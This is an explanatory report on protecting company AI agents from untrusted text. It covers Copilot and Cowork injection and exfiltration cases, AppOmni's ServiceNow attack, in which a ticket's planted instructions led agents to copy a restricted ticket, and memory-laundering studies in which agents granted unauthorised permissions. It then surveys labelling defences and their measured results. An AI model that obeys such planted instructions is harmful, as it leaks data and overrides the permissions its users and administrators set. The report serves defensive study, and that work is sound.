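In March 2026, text in an email could still put false security alerts into Copilot's summaries, according to *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026). Microsoft also fixed SearchLeak, which the Cloud Security Alliance describes as a critical flaw that exposed emails and files after one click on a link.

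### The block on outside email

One Copilot check does use a text's origin. An administrator can stop Copilot from referring to, summarising or drawing on emails from outside the company. The feature is in preview and off by default, and in November Microsoft postponed its general release from early 2027 to June 2027, according to Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026).

The software compares the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the company's list of its own domains. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which a message from Google about payments stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The block also applies to old emails, so the same question can produce a different answer than it did before.

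This is Biba's rule against reading lower-integrity data, with only two levels, inside and outside. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Microsoft calls the company's own files and email "trusted" in its notice. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that colleagues can be wrong too, but doesn't pursue the point. At Binance, every email sent from Engineer B's account while the attackers controlled it would have counted as internal.

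The sender's domain also doesn't reliably show where information came from. Suppose a stranger emails the manufacturer new bank details for the bearings supplier, and an accounts clerk forwards the email to a colleague with the note "Is this right?". The forwarded copy comes from an internal address, so Copilot could presumably use the bank details, even though the clerk was only asking whether they were correct.

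The block can also remove too much from Copilot's answers, including genuine emails from suppliers and from sister companies with their own Microsoft 365 systems, even if the companies have set up Microsoft's feature for linking related organisations. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests using an administrative unit, a defined group of accounts, to apply the block only to likely targets such as executives. However, Microsoft's documentation states that Copilot policies don't support administrative units, so a firm should test this approach before relying on it.

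### Official sites and verified pages

Until mid-2026, Copilot had no way to prefer the official copy of a file over another copy elsewhere in the company, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (2026). Administrators can now mark a SharePoint site as authoritative. Copilot then prioritizes that site's content in answers and search results, where users see the label "From your organization".

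The mark applies to whole sites. According to Microsoft's setup guide, a firm can mark up to 100 sites, and a change can take 72 hours to appear. The guide advises administrators to review the list regularly, but it mentions no rule that bases the mark on who can edit a site or removes it after an edit. LOMAC also rated files by their location, which caused problems in folders that held material from several kinds of writer.

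If the manufacturer marked the site that holds its "Supplier contacts" page, the dishonest colleague's edit would gain priority and an official label, which would make the fraud easier. Marking a site that only the finance department can edit would be much safer, but an administrator would have to check the editing rights first and again whenever the site's membership changed. Microsoft's *MC1310687* (2026) suggests marking sites such as HR, Legal and Communications, and notes that marking a site does not change its existing permissions.

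Priority also affects only ranking. In the 2024 attack on Copilot, priority might have ranked Alice's genuine report above Eve's, but Copilot could still have read Eve's file and followed the statement in it that it overrode all others. When the official site has nothing on a subject, a false file elsewhere may be the only source.

Microsoft does offer stricter controls. Restricted content discovery keeps Copilot away from chosen sites, and Restricted SharePoint Search limits which sites Copilot may refer to. Microsoft recommends Restricted SharePoint Search for limiting the data Copilot can use, but a firm could also use it to protect integrity by allowing only sites with few editors. The firm would need to test whether Copilot can still use a file that Eve shares directly with Bob.

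In company wikis and knowledge tools such as Notion and Guru, a designated person marks an individual page or entry as verified, often for a limited time. This is closer to endorsement, because someone is supposed to have checked the page. But if the page's owner is also its verifier, one person can write a false account number and verify it.

How a product treats edits to a verified page matters as much as who may verify it. If verification lasts 90 days and survives edits, a colleague who changes the account number on the second day gets about 88 days of verified status for the false number. If every edit cancels verification, the false number loses that status, but even a punctuation fix leaves the whole page unverified. An agent could avoid both problems by using the last verified version until somebody approves the new one.

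The firm also has to decide whether the agent should prefer verified pages or require them. An agent that ranks verified pages higher can still use an unverified one when it finds nothing better. If it needs a supplier's bank details and finds no verified page, it should stop and ask.

### Citations and approval

Copilot's answers include references to the business documents behind them "where possible", and Microsoft advises users to check those sources. A reader who follows the link may be able to look up the file's author and earlier versions, which the other checks don't use. This works only if the reader looks for that information and Copilot includes the citation. In 2024, an instruction in Eve's file was enough to make Copilot omit the citation.

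According to Microsoft's *Application card*, Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" is user approval. The agent shows the user a preview before it sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or modifies a file, and riskier actions also come with a risk level. The card also says Cowork isn't meant for financial transactions that bypass approval processes.

A preview shows what Cowork is about to do. If the agent drafts an email telling the accounts team to use a new account number, the user can check the recipients, the wording and the number. But as with FIDES's approval prompts, nothing in the document suggests that the user would see which page the number came from or who last changed it.

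Users can also choose "Don't ask again" for a type of action, and that choice lasts until the conversation ends. Suppose a clerk approves a harmless email, chooses that option, and then asks Cowork to read the supplier page and write to the accounts team. The approval covers the second email, even though the clerk gave it before Cowork read the page. Under a low-water-mark rule, reading a less trusted page would bring the previews back.

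Microsoft also has to decide correctly which actions are sensitive. In May 2026, Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, according to *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026). Those emails could contain images that loaded from an outside website, so opening a message could leak data to an attacker, even though sending it to the user probably looked safe.

Approval doesn't cover the agent's standing instructions either. Users can write custom skills, which are instruction files that Cowork finds in their OneDrive folder at the start of each conversation. Microsoft doesn't validate them. If a user gave a colleague editing rights to that folder, the colleague could change the agent's instructions as well as its data.

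### A ServiceNow ticket that recruited another agent

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as reports of a broken laptop. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that read and update the resulting tickets. People with few permissions write tickets so that people with more permissions will act on them, which makes tickets a natural route for this kind of attack.

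In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described an attack that used this route (The Hacker News, 2025). Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One could read and summarise incident tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and update records. He then added an ordinary user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

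The ordinary user put instructions in a ticket's description telling any agent that read it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one before doing its own job, and to find other agents if it needed help. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, Now Assist brought in the record-management agent, which copied the restricted contents. The ordinary user could then read them in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

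In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role and to email company data to outsiders. Costello doesn't report how often the attacks failed, so his tests don't establish how reliably they work.

Three default settings let the first agent recruit the second:

- Both of the language models that customers could choose for conversations supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find each other.
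- Now Assist put agents in the same team if a customer deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- It made each agent discoverable when the customer published it.

Unless the customer changed another setting, the agents also ran with the permissions of the user who started the conversation. The ticket's author could not read the restricted ticket, but the administrator could, and Now Assist ran both agents with the administrator's permissions.

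ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain it more clearly. AppOmni mentions no change to the defaults. Costello agreed that the cause wasn't a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Tymshare's compiler also worked as designed when it overwrote the bills. ServiceNow leaves each customer to discover that a convenient default gives ticket authors some influence over an administrator's agents.

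### AppOmni's advice and the missing rule

AppOmni advises customers to require human approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. Approval would give the administrator a chance to notice that a request to categorise a ticket had turned into a request to copy one. One ServiceNow setting, which is off by default, can override the approval requirement by letting an agent run all its tools unsupervised if any one of them is allowed to.

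AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into small teams, each with one task. This would have prevented the categorising agent from calling the record-management agent. But if an administrator asked the record-management agent itself to tidy up some tickets, it would still read their text with access to its powerful tools. AppOmni's last recommendation, to monitor agents for actions that don't fit their task, is reasonable, though AppOmni sells a product that does this.

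The main missing protection was Biba's low-water-mark rule, combined with his rule on calling other programs. If the administrator and the record-management agent were at level 2, and the ordinary user and their ticket were at level 1, the categorising agent would start at level 2 because the administrator started it. Reading the ticket would drop it to level 1, where it could not call the record-management agent, so the attack would stop before anything was copied.

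These rules wouldn't be enough if the categorising agent could copy text itself. Biba's integrity model lets a level 1 agent read a more trusted ticket and write to a level 1 ticket, so the agent could still leak a restricted ticket's contents. To prevent that, Now Assist would have to limit the agent to what both the administrator and the ticket's author may do. The agent then couldn't open the restricted ticket, because the author couldn't.

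Applied strictly, that limit would also block useful work. If an ordinary user isn't allowed to set a ticket's category or priority, an agent that had read the user's ticket couldn't set them either. ServiceNow could make a narrow exception by having the agent choose from a fixed list of categories and letting ordinary software record the choice. A dishonest author could still get a ticket into the wrong category, but couldn't use the exception to open another ticket or call another agent.

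## Agent memory: two independent people before stored text can drive an action

ServiceNow's agents read the planted ticket and acted on it in the same session. Many agents save notes between sessions, so a colleague's text can affect what an agent does weeks later. This undermines the low-water-mark rule, under which a demoted agent regains its integrity level by starting a new session with an empty context. If the agent then loads notes from the old session, the low-trust text comes back without its label.

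Suppose Dario in the manufacturer's warehouse writes a ticket in March: "Someone told me the bearings supplier may have changed banks. I think this is the new account." An agent that sorts tickets saves a note stating that the supplier's account is the number from the ticket. In April a finance clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier. The agent finds the note, which looks like its own knowledge and doesn't show that Dario was the source or that he was unsure.

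### How the label disappears

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found this behaviour in mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to turn conversations into short facts. Mem0 turned a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into a record that Alice had administrator clearance. An access-control agent then granted every request that this clearance would have allowed. The wording of the record mattered more than its source. Changing the record to "Alice is probably an admin" cut unauthorised grants from 81% of requests to 40% or less. Attributing the claim to a user, without adding "probably", made little difference on four of five models.

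Zhan, Guo and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of histories for *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) to measure how often saved text gains authority. In each pair, one history had a claim come from the user, and the other had the same claim come from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as a third party's report. They tried seven memory designs with seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations gave some of the unauthorised claims more authority than their source had. On average, the systems saved 26.0% of those claims and gave about two-thirds of the saved ones more authority. In a test that ran from saving a claim to acting on it, storing an authority label with each memory cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and barely affected ordinary tasks.

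The same thing happens without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example in which an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then restricts the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent's memory then lists refreshments as permitted, and the agent orders them. When models updated structured memories step by step, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and agents acted on those permissions in 99.0% of trials.

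Rebuilding the memory from the original records helped only briefly. In one small test, the agent took 2.5% of the unauthorised actions right after a rebuild and 48.1% after two more updates. Switching off the memory feature doesn't avoid the problem, because agents summarise their own context during any long session (*Compaction Laundering*, 2026).

### Authority that stays with the origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes that stored text should keep the authority of its origin. When the agent saves an item, a monitor (ordinary software outside the model) labels it according to the channel it arrived through. Text from the user or an approved tool can authorise an action, while the agent's own notes can only inform one. Untrusted text, such as a web page or another user's message, can't authorise anything, but the agent may mention it in an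 answer along with its source.

Like other integrity labels, this one doesn't record whether the text is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) also stresses this limit for its similar labels.

The design has to withstand three ways of "laundering" low-trust text:

- **Summarising:** The agent rewrites Dario's ticket in its own words. The note inherits the ticket's label.
- **Echoing:** A trusted reporting tool receives the ticket and repeats the number. The tool's output inherits the lowest label among its inputs.
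- **Repeating:** Dario puts the number in three more tickets. Untrusted copies don't count as confirmation, however many there are.

Before a payment, the monitor checks whether the account number came from untrusted memory. If it did, the payment goes through only when at least two independent trusted principals confirm the number or the user freshly authorises that exact payment. A principal is anyone or anything that can vouch for a value. Louck gives the example of an internal registry and a bank's confirmation.

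One hurried finance clerk can authorise Dario's number alone, so this is not quite a two-person rule. However, the approval works only once and only for that tool, account and amount. A manufacturer worried about its own staff would have to require a second confirmation even when the user approves. It would also have to keep the wiki search off the list of trusted tools, because a number from a trusted tool needs no confirmation.

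### What "non-malleable" means, and the proof

Write D(x) for the label that a defence gives to item x, and τ for any sequence of summarising, echoing and repeating. The defence is non-malleable if

D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x) for every x and every τ

Here ⊑ means "no more trusted than". Someone who controls only low-trust data can reword it, pass it through tools or copy it, but can't raise its label. Only a principal who already has the authority to raise the label can do so, as in endorsement.

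Louck wrote a small model of an agent's memory in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and used software to explore every state the model could reach. The model had three memory items, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. In all 3,270 states, untrusted text never caused a consequential action without the required approval. When Louck made the decision depend on the text itself, or on a link to its source that a paraphrase could break, the software found an attack in which the agent acts on the text after it has been saved and paraphrased.

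A further check showed that each step keeps the system safe, and Louck argues by hand that this extends to any number of items and sessions. The proof assumes that the monitor labels origins correctly and that the confirming principals are independent, and an insider would attack both assumptions.

Louck also ran five defences on eight models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often each defence allowed legitimate actions that had the required confirmations.

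| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the text | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking what a note derives from | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control that trusts memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fourth row is meant to represent CaMeL and FIDES, but it assumes that everything in memory is clean. A version that saved labels with its notes might do much better. The 100% for Louck's design depends on two confirmations being available. Louck leaves open how often a real firm would have them, and without them the user has to approve the action.

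In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) separately tested Louck's design on four models. Between 0.5% and 2.7% of attacks succeeded, but agents could recall only 2.0% to 9.6% of what users had asked them to remember, compared with at least 71.5% without a defence. This test used a strict reading of the design that withheld everything derived from outside content. A looser reading, which checked only security-relevant values, let through 39.4% of attacks in one test. The benchmark's attack figures include misleading answers, which Louck doesn't promise to prevent, as well as actions.

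### Labels for particular uses

SAFE-Mem tries to avoid this loss by limiting what each stored claim may be used for. Every claim has a kind (description, attribute, preference, rule or permission), an authority and a scope. The authority is the strongest kind of claim its source can establish, and the claim is treated as whichever is weaker, its kind or its authority. An outside document can establish only a description. If the firm treats tickets as documents, Dario's ticket can be used to answer "What did Dario say about the supplier's bank?" but not "Which account should we pay?"

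The scope is particularly useful among colleagues, because one person's authority doesn't extend to anyone else. Li, Kang and colleagues tested this on an agent that queries patient records, with misleading entries planted by one user in its shared memory. The agent drafted code for the wrong patient in response to 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the software blocked all of it. With the scope check off, 44.4% of the attacks ran. SAFE-Mem removed 2.0% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 70.4% for Louck's design.

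SAFE-Mem has no two-person rule, so if Dario persuades the finance clerk to tell the agent "Remember this as the supplier's account", the account number gets the clerk's authority.

### SPA and PerMIT

Girrens and Wang's SPA system, which writes its whole plan before reading anything, also keeps labels from one request to the next. It stores each result as a value, a label and a description. When the clerk asks for a payment in April, the planning model receives only the description, such as "supplier's bank account, from a ticket". SPA retrieves the value, with its March label, when the plan runs. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan.

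To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The low attack rate is weak evidence, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the planner could read stored values and the checks were off. SPA also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the firm has labelled its tools correctly. It has no endorsement step yet, so confirming Dario's number by phone wouldn't raise the stored copy's label. The clerk would have to type the number into a new request or enter it in a trusted record.

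*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memory from the main model behind placeholders, much as FIDES does with variables. It is built around a confirmation screen that shows a stored item's exact value, its source and the user's original instruction before the item reaches a tool. Approval creates a new, confirmed copy for that tool and leaves the original untrusted.

The first of two theorems states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or approved for that tool. The second covers two runs that start alike and have the same typed inputs and random choices, but different hidden text in memory. If the confirmation screens and the user's decisions are also the same, the agent behaves the same way in both runs. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the screen shows.

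The proof checker Lean verified both theorems for single-user runs of any length, which goes further than Louck's finite model. The theorems rely on correct source labels and accurate displays, and the first also assumes that whoever approves a value intends that use. Neither theorem shows that an approved account number is correct.

PerMIT's approvals are also broader than Louck's because they are tied to a value and a tool but not to the purpose, the amount or the other payment details. If the clerk approves Dario's account number to reimburse him €40 for work gloves, the agent may later use that number to pay an €18,400 invoice without asking again.

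In tests with planted memories, no attack succeeded when a language model made the confirmation decisions. But only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded even when every request was approved, so the model had few attacks to stop. Harmless tasks needed about one confirmation each in the configurations Jiang and colleagues counted. Models checking their own work wrongly rejected 3% to 14% of harmless requests, and smaller models wrongly rejected up to 34.1%.

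### Finding two independent approvers

Clark and Wilson's separation of duty needs two people who won't conspire. Louck's stricter definition of independence requires the two principals to have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and not rely on the same source of data. Two finance clerks might fail the second condition because the same IT department manages both accounts. They would fail the third if both looked up the number on the wiki.

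Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the principals:

| Principals the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two, in separate domains | 2 | 67% |
| Two, in separate domains | 3 | 0% |
| Two, in one domain, without a domain check | 2 | 67% |
| Two, in one domain, with a domain check | 2 | 0% |

The last row covers an attacker with two stolen accounts at the same company, like the Binance thieves. If the company counts as one domain, the accounts provide only one confirmation. But two honest employees would also provide only one, so the manufacturer couldn't have this protection and still let any two employees approve a payment. It would also need a confirmation from outside the company, such as the supplier's bank, or from a system that other people administer.

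The software cannot distinguish collusion from theft. Two dishonest colleagues in the same domain count only once, but two accomplices in separate domains can defeat a threshold of two. Louck suggests requiring at least three confirmations for large payments and permission changes, which means an attack needs more accomplices but also makes more work for honest staff.

Louck doesn't model approvers who confirm a value without checking it. PerMIT's analysis of shared memory does. Suppose an entry needs N approvals, the attacker controls f of them, and each honest reviewer spots a false entry with probability q. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all the honest ones miss it is

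(1 − q)^(N − f)

This is one part of PerMIT's full bound, which also covers disputed entries. For two approvers who each catch 70% of false account numbers, it gives a 9% chance that both miss one. The chance rises to 30% if one approver is the thief, and to 100% if the thief controls both approvers' accounts. The second check also adds nothing if both approvers are honest but carelessly compare the number with the same false wiki page.

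### Agents that approve each other's text

In Louck's design, an agent's own notes rank below trusted data, so they can't serve as one of the two confirmations. The design doesn't cover memory shared between agents, but PerMIT lets agents endorse shared entries. Jiang and colleagues ran communities of up to 90 agents in which an entry needed ten approvals before others could use it freely, and none of 12 planted entries received that many.

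Twelve is a small number, and all the agents in each community used the same family of models. In the PerMIT simulations, reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes raised the risk, so Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. Even that wouldn't help if Dario's ticket were every agent's only evidence, as the forged minutes were for Claudius and Seymour. An independent source does help. When Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory to compare with a false memory, they made no wrong grants and still approved the legitimate requests.

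### Withdrawing an approval

A firm may not learn for months that an approver's account was stolen. Louck's rule can only raise labels, not lower them, though its tamper-evident log would help an investigator find every decision that relied on the account. In PerMIT, once someone disputes a shared entry, other people must confirm it themselves before using it, but approvals that individual users have already given stay in force. The manufacturer would need to add a way to cancel both kinds of approval.

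## A purchasing agent in a firm of 2,000: what full labelling would require

All of these designs depend on someone having labelled the data correctly. To see how much work that takes, suppose the manufacturer wants full integrity labels for its purchasing agent. It has 2,000 employees, including a finance department of ten, all of whom can approve payments. The firm and its figures are invented.

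The agent has to pay the bearings supplier's €18,400 invoice, and it reads three sources:

- the supplier list, a finance record that four of the ten can edit
- the email thread about the invoice, which 30 employees and the supplier can write to
- the "Supplier contacts" wiki page, which all 2,000 employees can edit

### Combining the writer sets

Anything the agent writes carries the union of the writer sets it has read. If L, T and W are the sets for the list, the thread and the wiki page, the payment order's label is

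L ∪ T ∪ W = 2,000 employees and the supplier = 2,001 possible writers

Suppose the firm allows only finance staff, the set F, to influence payments:

writers(payment) ⊆ F

If the agent has read only the supplier list, the set has four members, all in finance, so the payment can go ahead. Reading the wiki page adds 1,990 people from other departments, and the software then blocks the payment, even if the agent opened the page only to find the supplier's phone number.

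Keeping the agent away from the wiki isn't enough, because the thread's writer set includes the supplier. Nor can the firm require every payment detail to come from finance, because suppliers write their own invoices and the firm couldn't pay anyone who sent one. It needs a rule that treats the account number differently from fields such as the reference line.

### The chance of a bad writer

Suppose each employee independently has a 0.1% chance of being malicious or having a stolen account. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one bad writer is

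1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Source | Possible writers on the staff | Chance of at least one bad writer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supplier list | 4 | 0.4% |
| Invoice thread | 30 | 3.0% |
| Wiki page | 2,000 | 86% |

The 0.1% is an assumption, since the studies of insider crime don't provide a rate. At 0.01%, the figure for the wiki page would be 18%.

Requiring two approvers helps a great deal on the same assumptions. The chance that the ten finance staff include at least one bad person is 1.0%, but the chance that they include at least two is

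1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.0045%

That is about 1 in 22,000, but the figure relies heavily on people's risks being independent, which is doubtful. One attacker can steal several accounts, as at Binance, and colleagues can recruit each other. If half of each person's 0.1% risk came from a single event, such as an attacker taking over the firm's login system and every account with it, the chance of at least one bad writer on the wiki would fall to 63%, because bad accounts would tend to turn up together. The chance of two bad approvers would rise to about 0.05%, roughly eleven times the earlier figure.

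The 86% is also not the chance that the wiki page is false. A dishonest employee may be stealing stock and have no interest in the page, or may not know that an agent reads it. Honest employees can also introduce errors by mistake. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing sources, and it gives the firm good reason to take account numbers from the list.

### Where the first labels come from

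Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed properly specified how data gets its first label. A firm can work out each document's writer set from its permissions or its edit history.

Relying on permissions is cautious, but the sharing settings don't show everyone who could make a change. If six IT administrators can add themselves to the group that edits the supplier list, the list has ten possible writers instead of four. The firm also needs to know the permissions at the time of each edit. If all staff could edit the list until March, an account number entered in February has 2,000 possible writers.

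An edit history can narrow the set to people who made changes. If 40 people have ever edited the wiki page, the chance that at least one of them is bad is 3.9%. This only works if the history is complete and nobody can alter it undetected. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that makes alterations detectable by giving each version a code computed from the content, the author, the time and the previous version's code. Anyone who later changes an author's name breaks the chain of codes from that point on. However, the chain remains valid if an authorised editor enters a false account number.

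ContextNest can also require someone other than the author to approve a version before agents may read it. That setting is off by default, and Sulpovar and colleagues don't try to deal with an approver who accepts false information.

In the paper's main example, a purchasing agent approves a vendor under an outdated risk policy because the search index holds both the old and current versions. In a 30-question test, giving the model only current, approved versions produced acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 90–93% for keyword search. The manufacturer would have the same problem if the bearings supplier really changed banks. An archived supplier list would have the wrong account number but its writer set would still be finance only, so the label also needs a date.

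Software can draft some of the labels. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic labelling on 20 real tools. The software identified the role of a tool's argument correctly 87.1% of the time and the origin of the data 77.4% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the origins were wrong, which is too many for payments, so someone would have to check the drafts.

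### Labelling passages

If the wiki page lists 60 suppliers and has one label, an edit to one supplier's phone number affects the label of all 60 account numbers. Labels on individual passages would avoid this, but the software would have to decide where each passage starts and ends.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats how to divide text into units for labelling as an open problem. A language model reads text as a stream of tokens, and the boundaries between tokens don't show which words belong together. The paper's practical options include labelling each message separately and labelling web text by the site it came from.

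Labelling each message separately works fairly well for the invoice thread, because the mail system records who sent each one. But replies often quote earlier messages. If Aisha in finance replies to Dario in the warehouse, the email sent under her name may quote his account number. The software would have to separate the quotation and give it Dario's label, or label the whole email with both names.

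ContextNest records one author for each version of a document, so the firm's software would have to compare successive versions to find out who wrote a particular line. For account numbers, a database with a separate field for each supplier would be simpler, because it can record who last changed each field.

### Keeping labels through indexes and summaries

An agent usually reads passages from a search index rather than the original file. Software cuts each file into passages, and the index normally stores their text and a numerical representation of its meaning. According to Sulpovar and colleagues, a standard index has no field for the author. The manufacturer would need to add the writer set to every entry and update it whenever the source changes.

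Summaries need a labelling rule as well. In SPA, which writes its plan before reading anything, the quarantined model's output takes the combined label of its inputs. Girrens and Wang also include the label of any condition the step depends on. If the plan pays the supplier only when the wiki lists it as approved, the payment carries the wiki's label even though the account number and amount came from finance. This covers one kind of implicit flow that FIDES does not.

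Such careful rules make label creep worse. At the extreme, known as label explosion, every item's label includes every source. If the agent writes a weekly purchasing summary that draws on the wiki, the summary's writer set contains all 2,000 employees, and so does the writer set of every report that uses the summary. After a few months, the labels on most of the agent's output would be correct but too broad to be useful.

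*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research on this. Labels could record how much information an output carries about each source. Software could remove a source and measure how the agent's actions change, or researchers could trace the influence inside the model. The paper doesn't offer a working system for any of the three, but earlier researchers had tried something close to the second.

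Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, let the software drop sources that the answer doesn't need. The model first answers using all the documents. The software then checks whether that answer, y, would have been nearly as likely with only the more trusted ones:

U(y | all documents) − U(y | trusted documents) ≤ λ

Here U measures how well the model predicts the answer from the documents, and λ is the loss the firm will tolerate. If the answer passes, the model writes a new one from the trusted documents alone. The new answer can safely carry the better label because the model had no access to the other documents while writing it. An attacker who manipulated the comparison could make the new answer worse but couldn't influence its wording.

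A better label was possible in 20 of the 40 agent conversations the researchers wrote. The method found it in 17 of those cases with the smaller of two Llama 2 models and in 19 with the larger. It did less well on questions about news articles, where it improved 57% of the labels that could be improved with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. These are old models, and 20 cases is a small sample.

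For the purchasing agent, the method would drop the wiki if the supplier list held the same account number, but if only the wiki had the number, the label would not change. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that the search is unnecessary when the firm knows in advance what label it needs. The firm can then retrieve only documents that meet that standard, which is clearly better for a payment. Their method is more useful for the weekly summary, because nobody knows yet how it will be used.

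The method has a side effect that would worry a finance department. If a trusted person repeats an untrusted claim, the claim gains a trusted label, because the model can produce it from the trusted person's text alone. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a convenient form of endorsement. But the wiki's account number would also gain a trusted label if Aisha repeated it in an email asking a colleague whether it was right.

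### What a signature adds

Digital signatures can protect a label from forgery. If the bearings supplier signs its invoices with a key that the manufacturer already holds, the software can confirm that nobody else in the thread wrote or altered the invoice. The invoice's writer set then shrinks from 31 to one.

A signature is less useful for text that an agent has derived from other text. It shows who signed an entry but not what the entry came from, as Ouyang and Hou (2026) explain in *MemLineage*. If the agent signs a note based on Dario's ticket, the signature is genuine but doesn't show that the content came from Dario. The note therefore also needs a record of its sources.

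A signature also doesn't establish that the contents are correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows signed material to get a better label only if a policy specifically permits it. A dishonest employee at the supplier could sign an invoice with a false account number, so the manufacturer should still check the number against its supplier list.

### Data without a label

The manufacturer will start with years of unlabelled files, including scanned contracts and the folders of people who have left. Treating them as trusted would make labelling pointless. In *SoK*, a review of 104 papers on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) treat data with a missing or unverifiable origin as low trust, and Siddiqui and colleagues give unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. Both rules are safe, but on the first day an agent following either one could do almost nothing that needed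 trusted data.

*APPA* describes a system with a third option, a partial label, which records what the software has determined so far and lists the sources it has not yet resolved. The agent can read and work with those sources. When it attempts an action that depends on their trust level, the software runs an approved function to determine the missing label. For a file on the finance drive, the function might look up the editing rights and the edit history. If no suitable function exists, the software blocks the action.

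Each function has a ceiling on the trust it can assign. For instance, the manufacturer could specify that the function for wiki pages may never give a page finance-level trust. The paper includes a proof that partial labels never allow an action that full labelling would have blocked, as long as each function's labels are at least as strict as the correct ones.

This would let the firm label the records that payments depend on first, and documents such as canteen menus later. The firm would still have to add writer sets, because APPA's labels can list individual readers but rank integrity only on a single scale.

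### A rule for each part of the payment

Once the data has labels, the firm has to decide who may influence what. For a payment, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the payment | Permitted source |
|---|---|
| Which supplier to pay | The purchase order |
| Account number | The supplier list |
| Amount | The invoice, if it matches the order and the delivery note |
| Reference line | The invoice |
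| Whether to pay now | The finance department's payment schedule |

Fan and colleagues built a monitor called PACT that applies rules of this kind to each argument of a tool call, as Costa and colleagues had suggested for FIDES. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest of five models, and the agents completed 38.1–46.4% of their tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL at the same level of security. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mostly to wrong labels and roles, since PACT made no mistakes on their diagnostic tests when they supplied the correct ones.

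PACT doesn't cover an attack that makes the agent call the wrong tool with trusted values. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this by also requiring authority for the action itself. Its system, CXI, issues a single-use permission for one exact action. An email in the thread therefore couldn't make the agent pay the same invoice twice, even if every field was correct.

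CXI tracks what influenced the choice of a value as well as where its characters came from. Suppose a dishonest employee secretly owns a small company already on the supplier list. They write in the thread that the bearings supplier now bills through that company. The agent looks up the company's account number in a finance-only record, so the number passes a simple check of its origin. Under CXI, the choice of company still counts as coming from the thread, so the software blocks the payment.

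CXI lets useful facts through with typed releases, in which ordinary code checks a value from untrusted text and then allows it in one named field. An invoice number from the supplier's email could fill the reference line but no other field. The word "approved" in the same email could appear in a comment, but it couldn't fill the approval field. If another agent later reads that comment, the text counts as untrusted again.

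In a test with 400 coding tasks, the agents completed 231 safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the action had no authorisation. In the other 35, the agent acted within the rules but didn't solve the task.

The rules took considerable work. The policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and Santos-Grueiro wrote 141 tests for the code that checks values. His first audit still found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including approvals that the system accepted in ordinary language. The manufacturer's purchasing agent needs far fewer actions, but the firm's finance staff would have to help write the rules because they know which records determine a payment.

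### Endorsement and blocked payments

The rules will block some payments that the firm wants to make. If the bearings supplier really has changed banks, the new account number may appear only in an email. When an action is blocked, APPA's software lists steps that could make it permissible. If the problem is low trust, these steps never include reading more documents, because another source can only lower the label or leave it unchanged. The agent can instead request approval for that one action, or use an approved program that turns the data into a trusted form.

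It can also prevent the problem by reading an untrusted page in a separate branch of the conversation. The branch starts with the main conversation's label and may return only values in a fixed format, such as a date or a choice from a list. The main conversation can then keep its label if the firm has decided to trust such values. Like FIDES's yes-or-no answers, they can still be false, so the firm shouldn't extend that trust to an account number.

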